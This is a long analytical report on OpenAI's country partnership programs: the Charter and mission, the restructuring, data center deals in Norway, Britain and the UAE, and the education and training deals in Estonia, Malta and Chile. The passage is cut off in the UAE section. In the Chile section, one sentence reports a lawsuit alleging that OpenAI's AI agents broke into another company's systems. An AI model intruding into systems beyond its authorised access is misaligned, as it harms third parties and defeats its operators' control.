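# Country partnership programs for frontier AI and the promise to benefit all of humanity

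## What are country partnership programs, and what promise are they judged against?

A country partnership program is a standing offer from an AI developer to governments. The developer supplies some mix of access to its AI, models adapted to the country, data centers and training, and negotiates the details with each government. The main example is OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025 by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. The deals vary widely in size. Stargate UAE is a giant data center campus in Abu Dhabi, while the agreement with Chile, announced in November 2026, covers AI in public administration, skills for civil servants and help for local startups.

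OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, but each country partnership is with one government. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) repeats that mission and describes a version of ChatGPT that the company was piloting for Estonian students, adapted to the local curriculum and teaching methods. The schools' app, AI Leap, runs on OpenAI's education product. The Estonian education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI tailored the app together, and GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that it has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools. When OpenAI announced the schools agreement, Estonia's president, Alar Karis, said it would help Estonia become "the world's smartest nation". That goal is for Estonia to outdo other countries, which OpenAI's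 promise to all of humanity also has to cover.

### Why governments buy frontier AI instead of building it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network, using many thousands of specialized chips, and keeps adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. A second and far cheaper stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves, such as its tone and which requests it refuses. OpenAI makes country versions by applying more post-training to the model it already has. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company does not train a new model for each market, because the cost would be prohibitive.

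Most states lack the resources for the first stage. OpenAI's blueprint for American infrastructure (2025) lists advanced chips, data, energy and skilled people as the inputs AI needs, and few countries have enough of all four. Albergotti says only the United States and China can develop frontier models, while OpenAI says more loosely that only a small number of countries can.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in governments believing this. Still, the people on the buying side seem to agree. Schwartz (2025), in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, reported a panel in Malaysia where Kiril Evtimov, chief technology officer of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, argued that countries will have to be inventive where costs run too high. His example was to use open-source models, which anyone can download and run, for particular jobs such as government services. (G42 is OpenAI's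 partner in the UAE, so Evtimov is not exactly a disinterested witness either.)

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. Frontier AI needs data centers to train models and then to run them in response to users' requests, which is called inference. A data center's size is usually measured by its electrical power. The UAE campus is planned at one gigawatt, which OpenAI says is roughly enough for a small American city.

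When a country's citizens can already reach ChatGPT over the internet, the main benefit of a data center at home is a say over where the country's data goes. Hospital records or tax files can stay inside the border and under domestic law. The country may also get a more dependable share of computing capacity and any local industry that grows up around the site. It does not automatically get the model, since the developer can run it there without sharing the weights.

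Sovereign AI, a term that comes up in nearly every one of these deals, is AI over which a state has some control. The state may control where the AI runs, the data, the chips, the model weights or how the model behaves, and it can control one of these without the others. When OpenAI writes that governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us", it means AI that fits a country's language, laws and values and is built on an OpenAI model. Evtimov acknowledged in Schwartz's report that the open-source route has limits too: "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get."

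### The pledge to all of humanity

OpenAI's mission is one sentence long: to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The fullest account of what the company takes this to involve is its Charter, a short public document from 2018. There OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the heading of broadly distributed benefits it then makes three commitments that bear on country deals:

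- It will use whatever influence it gains over the deployment of AGI to see that AGI serves the benefit of all.
- It will avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power".
- Its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is the obligation of someone who manages a thing on another's behalf, as a trustee does, to put that other party's interests first. OpenAI adds that it expects to need a lot of money, and promises to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

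OpenAI presents its localization work as part of fulfilling the mission, so it seems fair to judge the work by that standard. One could still argue that the first commitment doesn't cover a school chatbot in 2026, because it is only about AGI. The second commitment, on concentrated power, refers to "AI or AGI", so it already applies to the products OpenAI sells to governments.

It is much less clear what "benefits all" requires. It could mean that every person gains something, that the gains are spread evenly, or merely that humanity as a whole comes out ahead. OpenAI's tax filings, which Gioino (2026) compared year by year in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, used to be more specific. In its filings for 2016 (the first) through 2023, OpenAI stated the aim that AI's benefits be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The filing for 2024 has only the one-sentence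 mission. Most of the attention went to the removal of "safely" in the same edit, but the loss of "evenly" matters more for deals with individual countries.

OpenAI's mission sentence and its 2018 Charter both appear to remain in force after the restructuring of October 2025. That restructuring turned OpenAI's business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The chair of the board announced the change in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), writing that the company has the same mission as the Foundation. The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. A memorandum of understanding is usually a statement of intent without legal force, but this one is firmer and names the court in San Francisco that will settle disputes.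 It requires the company's mission to be identical to the nonprofit's. It also requires the company to publish the Charter, which it describes as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission".

It is less clear how tightly the Charter's principles bind the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reads the agreement as obliging the company to adopt the Charter. The clause uses the weaker verb "publish", though it would be awkward for a company to publish principles that it "will use" and then disown them. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, but the agreement requires no such notice for a change to the Charter. On safety and security decisions, directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain points out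 that OpenAI has not said publicly how far it thinks "safety and security" extends. A contract for school licenses or a foreign data center may well fall largely outside that category, and directors can then weigh profit too.

OpenAI's leaders have restated the pledge several times since. In *Our principles*, chief executive Sam Altman (2026) set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not mention the Charter, but he tied country deals to the mission by giving universal prosperity as the reason for "pushing to build datacenters all around the world". In its public policy agenda of June 3, OpenAI (2026) presented the same five principles as a guide to its policy work.

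Five days later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the fullest recent version of the promise, *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They promised to work against power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals" and set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Unlike the Charter, which doesn't list who might hold too much power, the 2026 text names governments, which are the customers in a country partnership program. Altman and Pachocki also want many countries to "build, benefit, and hold power", so selling to governments doesn't contradict the promise. But a deal could spread power across more countries while concentrating it inside the country that signed.

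Other AI developers have made promises similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said its purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has described its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity.

### What OpenAI offered in May 2025

OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries on May 7 as an initiative within Stargate, a project to build AI data centers. It had unveiled Stargate that January with President Trump, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The first Stargate campus was under construction in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI wrote that many countries had asked for their own Stargates.

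The offer begins with data centers inside the partner country. OpenAI says these centers support the sovereignty of the country's data, build new local industries, and make it easier to customize AI and to use national data privately and legally.

The next part of the offer is a customized ChatGPT for citizens, intended to improve health care, education and public services. OpenAI promised AI "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country", adapted to its language and culture while "respecting future global standards". Those standards did not exist yet. On launch day, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* identified how far the customization could go as one of the big open questions, and one that matters to countries choosing between American and Chinese systems. OpenAI published rules on customization only later.

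In the item on security and safety controls, OpenAI mostly commits to keep investing in the processes and physical security needed to run and protect its own models as they grow more powerful. The item also includes respect for human rights and democratic processes, and a hope for "global democratic input" into AI, for which OpenAI gave no mechanism.

Then there is money, which flows in both directions. OpenAI and local investors would together raise a national start-up fund, so that the new infrastructure leads to new companies and jobs. In return, partner countries would invest in the wider Stargate project, and thereby, in OpenAI's words, in "continued US-led AI leadership". This is the one item that asks something of the partner. It is also the hardest to square with a simple picture of a company spreading benefits outward, since part of the partner's capital goes into a project that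 OpenAI itself ties to American leadership. (A defender would say that more computing capacity anywhere makes AI cheaper everywhere, which is roughly Altman's argument about universal prosperity.)

OpenAI's first goal was ten projects with individual countries or regions, and it planned to expand from there. In the announcement, it gave no prices and did not say who would own the data centers or whether anyone else would ever hold the model weights. Some of that vagueness was deliberate. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios that there would be no single standard deal and that some places might only want a model for a specific purpose. Later that month, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said at the Malaysian panel that OpenAI would also work with countries that can't afford a multibillion-dollar data center.

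### "Democratic AI" and the American government

OpenAI described what it was spreading as "democratic AI", which it defines as the development, use and deployment of AI in a way that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". Its three examples are people being free to choose how they work with AI and direct it, governments not using AI to amass control, and a free market keeping competition free. The opposite is authoritarian AI, which governments would deploy to consolidate power. By June, OpenAI was naming China as the rival. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) describes China as advancing an "autocratic version of AI" with the aim of leading the world by 2030.

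This definition describes the AI and how people use it, but not the partner. OpenAI's announcement does not require a partner government to be elected, and the first country to sign up, the UAE, is a monarchy. Whether that is a flaw depends on what one thinks the program is for. If the aim is to reward democracies, it is a large omission. If the aim is to get AI with certain protections built in to as many people as possible, people living under a monarchy arguably have the most to gain, provided the deal keeps those protections.

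OpenAI wrote that it believes partnering closely with the US government is "the best way to advance democratic AI". Its only argument for this was the contrast with authoritarian systems. It seems to assume that AI under American leadership will be democratic, but a European minister could accept OpenAI's definition of democratic AI and still doubt that. Lehane said that the world will have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, and that there is limited time to influence the choice.

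On a more practical level, the US government controls exports, so OpenAI has to work with it to determine where its technology can go, as Axios noted. Axios also reported that OpenAI needs to expand abroad for its huge investments to pay off, and that the program fitted the Trump administration's goal of beating China in AI. OpenAI would therefore have had to work closely with Washington whatever it believed about democracy, though this does not show that its stated reason is insincere.

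### Who is served, and on whose terms

Each deal therefore raises the question of who it serves. In Estonia, the users are school students. In February 2026, while the details were still under discussion, Albergotti reported that OpenAI and G42 were working on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government's own use. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. A deal can serve a government without serving the people who live under it, and a deal that serves both can still do nothing for other countries.

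The other question is who sets the terms on which the country gets its AI. Kwon's answer in Malaysia, as Schwartz reported it, was "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." That answer leaves out the US government, which decides whether the chips can be exported.

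## What have governments signed up for, and what has come of it?

OpenAI planned to start with ten projects, and by January 2026 it listed eleven countries: Argentina, Australia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Some of these partnerships are mainly with companies. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), which contains the list, describes collaborations with "governments and companies". In Australia the main partner it names is NEXTDC, a data center operator. In Germany it is the software company SAP, which is to bring OpenAI's tools to government agencies through a cloud service that meets German rules on privacy and legal oversight.

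The agreements usually provide a data center, AI for schools, subscriptions for citizens, or training for civil servants and help for start-ups. Looking at what each one provides is more useful than counting countries, which shows little about what any government has agreed to.

### Data centers: Norway and the sites that lost their tenant

Norway was going to have OpenAI's first European data center, near the Arctic town of Narvik, where hydropower is cheap and the climate helps with cooling. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* set out a plan for 230 megawatts of capacity, with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs (the specialized chips that run AI) by the end of 2026. Nscale, which builds and rents out data centers, would design and build the site and own it equally with the Norwegian investment company Aker.

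OpenAI's role was to be a customer for the site's capacity. It wrote that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker" (buyer), with the option to take more later. This wording doesn't commit OpenAI to buying anything. According to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*, OpenAI was supposed to take about half of the capacity.

In April 2026, Microsoft took over the Stargate Norway data center from OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that Microsoft would rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips at Narvik, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment at the site, and that OpenAI had held talks with Nscale but reached no agreement. OpenAI now plans to rent computing capacity in Norway from Microsoft, which Techzine describes as the cheaper route.

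Construction is going ahead. In September, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reported that the contractor Hent had signed for three buildings totaling 100 megawatts, that work had begun and that Hent planned to finish in 2027. The article still called OpenAI a customer, which is presumably true only through Microsoft. In November, *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) described the site as under construction and named Microsoft among the partners. (The headline, about Microsoft dropping a contract option, refers to a site in Texas.) On November 23, *Nvidia’s Grip on Nordic AI* (Teige, 2026) reported that one of Nvidia's partners in northern Norway was still preparing to install tens of thousands of chips. The target of 100,000 chips by the end of the year looks out of reach.

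Norway may have lost research access for its universities and support for developers who build in Norwegian and Sámi. OpenAI's January list promised both as part of Stargate Norway, but ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reported that the Stargate Norway name seems to be gone. It is unclear whether Microsoft or Nscale has taken on those promises. Private companies own the site and pay for it, so Norwegian taxpayers were never the main investors, and most of the jobs should come regardless of who rents the buildings.

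A week earlier, on April 9, an OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro that the company was pausing Stargate UK, another plan to rent capacity from Nscale. The British government did have a signed agreement with OpenAI, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, but by its own terms it is voluntary and not legally binding, so the government could not have used it to make OpenAI go ahead with the project. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reported that Google was taking Nscale's London site and that OpenAI had cut its overall infrastructure forecast from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion.

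OpenAI has announced more sites elsewhere. Its January list includes a campus in Sydney that NEXTDC is to develop for A$7 billion, and new capacity in South Korea with Samsung and SK. Its wording on Argentina became firmer over three months for no visible reason. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Argentina’s AI opportunity* (2025) described a collaboration with Sur Energy that "hopes to bring" a Stargate project to Latin America. By January, OpenAI was saying that OpenAI for Argentina "will establish new data center capacity". Given what happened in Norway and Britain, a government would be wise to ask whether OpenAI has signed a lease for any site it announces.

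### The turn toward adoption and the "capability overhang"

OpenAI put George Osborne, a former British finance minister, in charge of the program in December 2025, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. The next month, he and Chris Lehane pitched it to officials at Davos with a new list of offers: education, health, skills certificates, cybersecurity, disaster preparedness and start-up accelerators. A country can take any of these without building a data center. OpenAI hasn't given up on data centers abroad. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that Osborne has courted Canada for them. But the deals with Malta and Chile that followed the Davos pitch were about getting people to use AI.

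OpenAI justifies this turn by pointing to what it calls the capability overhang, the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. It argues that AI is improving quickly while most people still ask it simple questions, and that economic gains come only when people delegate real work to it. OpenAI concludes that access is necessary but not enough, and that governments should also give their people the skills and incentives to use AI for harder things. Osborne (2026) warns in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that a few countries will otherwise pull ahead while the rest fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse.

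The evidence comes from ChatGPT usage. Models write out intermediate reasoning before answering difficult questions, and OpenAI used the number of tokens (small chunks of text) in that reasoning as a measure of how deeply someone uses AI. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many of these tokens as the median user. Across more than 70 countries, users in the leading countries used three times as many as users in the lagging ones. OpenAI employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical user.

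These numbers support the argument less well than they seem to. To compare people with the same tools, OpenAI based its comparisons of reasoning only on ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. Few people in a poor country can afford that, and those who do are likely to be unusually heavy users, as OpenAI admits in its note on method. The countries with the highest average were Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam, and Osborne's article cites Vietnam's and Pakistan's high rankings as a sign that advanced adoption is not confined to wealthy nations. That may be true, but a ranking of subscribers can't establish it, since a Pakistani who pays for ChatGPT may well be a professional programmer.

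The sevenfold gap is also less alarming than it sounds. The heaviest users of spreadsheets probably do many times more with them than the typical user, and most of the others aren't missing out on much. Reasoning tokens measure how much computation the model does, which is different from how much the user benefits. To connect the two, OpenAI relies on a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 enterprises, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But enthusiasts would both use more features and report bigger savings, so the survey is weak evidence that the features themselves save time.

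The better evidence, to my mind the report's strongest, would be the figures on people who already have everything.

Among paying users of the enterprise version, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used the reasoning models, although their employers had bought both. OpenAI does not show that a deal with a government closes this gap between access and use, because the report does not compare usage in any country before and after that country signed.

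OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want deeper use, and a training course costs far less than a data center. But it made the argument in January, about three months before the Norwegian and British projects fell through, so the argument did not begin as an excuse for those failures.

### Schools: Estonia

OpenAI (2026) launched Education for Countries on January 21 as the education branch of the program. Its first members were Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the UAE and the association of Italian university rectors. Members get ChatGPT Edu (the version for schools and universities) and training and certificates for teachers, and they take part in research on how AI affects learning. Teachers normally join first, and secondary school students join through small pilots. Singapore joined in May, and OpenAI said it would announce another group later in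 2026.

Estonia has gone furthest with school students. Its AI Leap program gives students and teachers free AI tools. According to THE Journal's *Estonia to Roll Out ChatGPT Edu for all Secondary Schools* (2025), the Estonian government and private companies planned a joint foundation to run it. The first year was for about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers. *Estonia* (2025), from Eurydice, the European Union's education information network, describes the plan to add vocational schools and the new tenth grade in 2026, with another 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers.

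*Estonia Expands AI in Schools With ChatGPT Edu Rollout* puts AI Leap's budget at €3.2 million, rising to €6 million in 2026. The initial €3.2 million is about €140 for each person in the first year, though AI Leap also trains teachers. The arrangement has a budget, an organization and a product in daily use, unlike a statement of intent. GovInsider reported that AI Leap also uses Google's Gemini models, so the arrangement isn't exclusive.

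Schools seem to want AI Leap. Ivo Visak, who runs the program, told the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht that heads of vocational schools had been almost cross that it had not reached them sooner (*Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi*, 2026).

Student take-up was slower than the announcements suggest. The learning app opened to all students in the program in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts and just under half of those used the app each week, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. If the planned 20,000 students were all eligible, fewer than one in five used it weekly. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers". Many more students may have signed up that spring, or "reaches" may only mean that they could have an account.

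Part of the reason may be that people in some schools did not know how to create an account or change a password. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) reports this from visits to five schools between February and April and interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers. It was written by a participant in AI Leap's student program who began as a skeptic and was most surprised by how much the schools differed.

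AI Leap and two youth organizations held discussions with 950 students in 18 Estonian schools. Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026) reported that the students' most frequent point was that AI can't replace teachers and classmates. Educators fear that students will depend on chatbots and stop thinking for themselves, according to ARY News' *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*, and a small group of students refuses to use AI at all.

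The AI Leap foundation also commissioned an independent risk analysis from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. It covers 12 risks, including data protection, the reliability of grades, the role of the teacher and the future of the Estonian language. According to Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), the central conclusion is that AI can strengthen Estonian education only if educational goals steer the technology. When it published the analysis, AI Leap fairly noted that a risk scenario is not a prediction. It also said that reducing the risks would take cooperation between the foundation, schools, the state, researchers and technology companies, which spreads the responsibility rather widely.

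### A year of ChatGPT Plus: Malta

Malta's deal, from May 2026, is aimed at individuals more than institutions. Eligible people who complete an AI course from the University of Malta get a free year of ChatGPT Plus. The course covers what AI is, what it can't do and how to use it responsibly at home and at work. OpenAI (2026) presented the scheme as being for all Maltese citizens, and the details extend it to residents and to citizens abroad. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a public body, distributes the subscriptions.

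At the $20 a month that OpenAI cites for Plus, each one-year subscription would cost $240. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether Malta pays that price, a lower one or nothing. It published the announcement before the first phase began and set no target for how many people should finish the course.

The course makes this more than a giveaway and fits the overhang argument well, because people learn to use the tool before they get it. But the subscription ends after a year. Unless Malta renews it, people who have built ChatGPT Plus into their work will have to start paying or go back to the free version, as they would after a free trial. Osborne hopes that other countries will copy the scheme and calls intelligence "a national utility", though a utility is not normally supplied on a one-year introductory offer.

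### Training and start-up help: Chile

The science ministry leads for Chile in the partnership that OpenAI announced on November 17, 2026. The newspaper El Mercurio obtained the three-page memorandum, and its account appears in Grupo de Diarios América's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026). The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, and Sam Altman signed it. Besides the training and the start-up help, they agreed to explore using OpenAI's products in government, including ChatGPT Edu and tools for cybersecurity and health.

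OpenAI's memorandum with Chile does not commit anyone to invest, to buy a minimum amount or to put infrastructure in the country. A ministry that wants a service has to negotiate a separate contract. Constantin describes the memorandum as non-binding, with the details of what each side provides still to come, and notes that it has the support of a US Commerce Department program for promoting American AI abroad. A joint team will set goals and write a first work plan. The text sets out almost no regular activity beyond a monthly working meeting between OpenAI and the ministry.

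That meeting may be valuable to OpenAI. According to El Mercurio, the agreement gives the company access to the Chilean state, with direct links to public bodies, universities and new businesses. Chile gets advice and training, and is not obliged to buy anything.

Minister Lincolao called Chile the first Latin American country to sign up. Argentina had been on OpenAI's list since January, but a private company leads the Argentine project, which may be why Lincolao didn't count it.

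Most of the criticism in Chile has been about data. Gael Yeomans, a deputy from the left-wing Frente Amplio, asked whether OpenAI would get access to Chileans' data, and for what purpose. The memorandum doesn't settle this, because it leaves the terms for data and information security to future contracts. Eduardo Cretton, a deputy from the right-wing UDI, didn't address the question. He replied that some people would apparently like the state to remain a pedal-powered tank that sends citizens from one office to another. Patricio Cofré, a consultant at EY who welcomed the agreement, came closer to addressing it when he said the agreement would need clear rules on data and measurable results.

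Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist and winner of Chile's national prize for applied science, objected to OpenAI as a partner, asking whether Chile wants to depend on a company "con tan poca ética" (with so little ethics). Two days before the article appeared, California's Attorney General had sued OpenAI over alleged security failures, after its AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. The danger of dependence seems remote while Chile has bought nothing, but it would become real if the monthly meetings led to contracts across the ministries.

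A memorandum can also come with money from the developer. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore* describes OpenAI's commitment of more than S$300 million, centered on an applied AI laboratory. Greece's memorandum of September 2025 is somewhere in between. Reuters' *Greece, OpenAI agree deal to boost innovation in schools, small businesses* (2025) reported that it covers ChatGPT Edu for secondary schools, plus technology and credits for start-ups.

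### Have the users benefited?

OpenAI's May 2026 update lists "concrete signals of positive impact" from the first education partners. Most are counts that show people took part in the programs. In Jordan, more than a million students and 100,000 teachers have "engaged" an AI assistant called Siraj, which could mean anything from studying with it daily to opening it once. In Kazakhstan, more than 84,000 educators completed training, and 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month. That is about 34 prompts each, or roughly one a day, which suggests that many teachers tried the tool and fewer rely on it. In Greece, OpenAI's accelerator chose 21 start-ups from 240 applications.

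Surveys of educators come a little closer to measuring benefit. In an early university survey in Slovakia, more than nine in ten educators reported higher productivity and estimated that they saved around five hours a week, but OpenAI did not say how many people responded. According to the Korean summary *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), OpenAI's November 2026 report *Responsible AI in Education* includes a survey of 828 Estonian teachers after the first year. Of these, 794 used AI in their work, and the 723 who estimated their time savings reported an average of 1.8 hours a week.

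The Slovak and Estonian figures may differ because the teachers have different jobs. But both are teachers' guesses about their own time, and teachers who like AI are probably more willing to fill in a survey about it. OpenAI deserves some credit for also publishing a less favorable result from the same Estonian data, on the students' learning app. Its average satisfaction score was 3.07 out of 5, and its net promoter score was −27.5, from 182 respondents. A net promoter score is the percentage of people who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who are lukewarm or worse, so the second group was much larger.

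None of this shows whether students learn more. OpenAI writes in the November report that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. The Estonian study should provide some. OpenAI, AI Leap, the University of Tartu and Stanford are following about 20,000 students over time. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes the study's measures as a way to capture how students learn in real classrooms, beyond their final exam scores. The researchers expected first findings later in 2026, but the November report still had no results on learning.

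The results may be hard to interpret when they come. Nearly every upper secondary school in Estonia has access, so the obvious comparison is between students who use the app a lot and students who don't, and those groups probably differ in other ways. In international test data, for example, students who said they use chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science than those who don't, but Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, cautioned that this does not mean the chatbots caused the gap. Weaker students may just ask chatbots for more help.

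A randomized trial avoids this difficulty, because chance decides who gets the AI. OpenAI has run one with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some used ordinary online resources, and the others used one of two versions of ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students toward an answer. TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time* reports that the study-mode students scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics, but that results were mixed across the two subjects. This is encouraging, but the trial covered only college students and a single round of exams, so governments can't learn from it how three years of chatbot use would affect a sixteen-year-old.

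OpenAI's November report advises governments to arrange independent evaluations that the supplier cannot veto. The Estonian study falls short of that standard because OpenAI, the supplier, is one of the research partners. OpenAI has promised to publish the findings, and two universities are involved, which should help.

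## What is Stargate UAE, and who builds, pays for and uses it?

Stargate UAE is a group of data centers in the desert outside Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. It was the first OpenAI for Countries project and has gone much further than the Norwegian and British projects did under OpenAI's name. By December 2026, the first two buildings were finished but not yet running.

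### From selling software to building a campus

OpenAI and G42 were partners well before the country program existed. In October 2023, G42 (2023) announced that it would use OpenAI's models in products for finance, energy, health care and public services in the UAE and the region. The models would run in Microsoft's Azure cloud data centers, and G42 would give priority to OpenAI's needs. The companies disclosed no financial details, according to The Circuit's *G42 partners with OpenAI to bring ChatGPT tools to the Middle East*. In G42's statement, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, already used the language of OpenAI's mission, looking forward to "a future where AI benefits all of humanity".

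President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a far larger site, the UAE–US AI Campus, during Trump's visit on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile, five-gigawatt campus that G42 would build and then operate with several American companies. The campus is based on an agreement between the U.S. and UAE governments that also covers American conditions on access to the chips.

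A week later, on May 22, the companies announced Stargate UAE as a one-gigawatt part of that campus. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI thanked Trump for making the deal possible. OpenAI for Countries was only fifteen days old, so the negotiations had almost certainly started before the program launched.

### Who does what, and who pays

G42 builds the site through Khazna, its data center company. The launch statement, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), gives these roles to the others:

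- OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster.
- Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, which contain the AI chips.
- Cisco provides the network and "zero-trust" security, an approach in which the network keeps checking users and devices instead of trusting whatever is already inside.
- SoftBank is a partner with no stated task. It is an investor, so its part is presumably financial.

G42 pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). The research group Epoch AI, which tracks large data centers, thinks G42 probably owns the chips too, and its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI as the user. If Epoch AI is right, the UAE side is paying for most of the site, and OpenAI is something like a tenant that also helps run it.

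OpenAI described the deal as "dual investments", one in the Abu Dhabi cluster and the other by the UAE in Stargate sites in the United States. Based on public disclosures, the UAE is the main investor in both, although the phrase suggests that each side contributes.

It's much less clear what OpenAI owes in return. The launch statements don't specify a rent, a minimum capacity or a contract length. The Norwegian plan had the same gap, and OpenAI was able to withdraw from it.

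Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. He is also deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairs its council on AI. Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign investment fund, is one of G42's backers. G42 is hard to separate from the government, unlike the private companies OpenAI dealt with in Norway, which had their own money at risk. For most purposes, it seems safest to treat G42 as an arm of the ruling family's state.

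### How 200 megawatts, one gigawatt and five gigawatts fit together

News reports use three capacity figures, sometimes for what sounds like the same thing. The first two buildings of Stargate UAE account for 200 megawatts, and Stargate UAE as a whole is one gigawatt. The campus that contains it is five gigawatts, so four-fifths of the campus would be for other projects.

Epoch AI has estimated the computing power in units of the H100, an older Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick.

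| Part of the project | Power | Computing power (Epoch AI) | Cost (Epoch AI) | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 megawatts | 253,000 H100-equivalents | $7.6 billion | Built, about to go through testing |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | About 2 million H100-equivalents | $37.9 billion | Preparations for the next phase starting |
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 gigawatts | No estimate | No estimate | Layout apparently under revision |

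The full cluster would have five times the power of the first two buildings but eight times the computing capacity, presumably because the later buildings would get newer chips. Reuters gives a lower cost of $30 billion for the full gigawatt. The two cost figures may count different things, and a gap this large isn't surprising when four-fifths of the project is unbuilt.

Epoch AI's median estimate for finishing the full gigawatt is January 2028. I would expect it to take longer.

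Epoch AI's latest satellite image, from November 2025, shows only two buildings. In Epoch's most optimistic scenario, construction of eight more would start the following month. A year later, Khazna was only beginning to prepare for the next phase. The first two buildings took about 18 months from land clearing to completion. If the others take as long and start in early 2027, they will be ready in the second half of 2028.

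That would fit what G42 told reporters in October 2025. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported that the company expected the full gigawatt in three years. But Varghese, writing about what seems to be the same update in *New update on Stargate UAE*, reported that the rest of the cluster had no confirmed completion date, so G42 was probably hoping for three years rather than committing to it.

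At full capacity, the whole campus could use electricity equal to as much as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The plan is to power it with nuclear, solar and natural gas.

### Construction in a war

In December 2025, Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, said the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 people were working on the site, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

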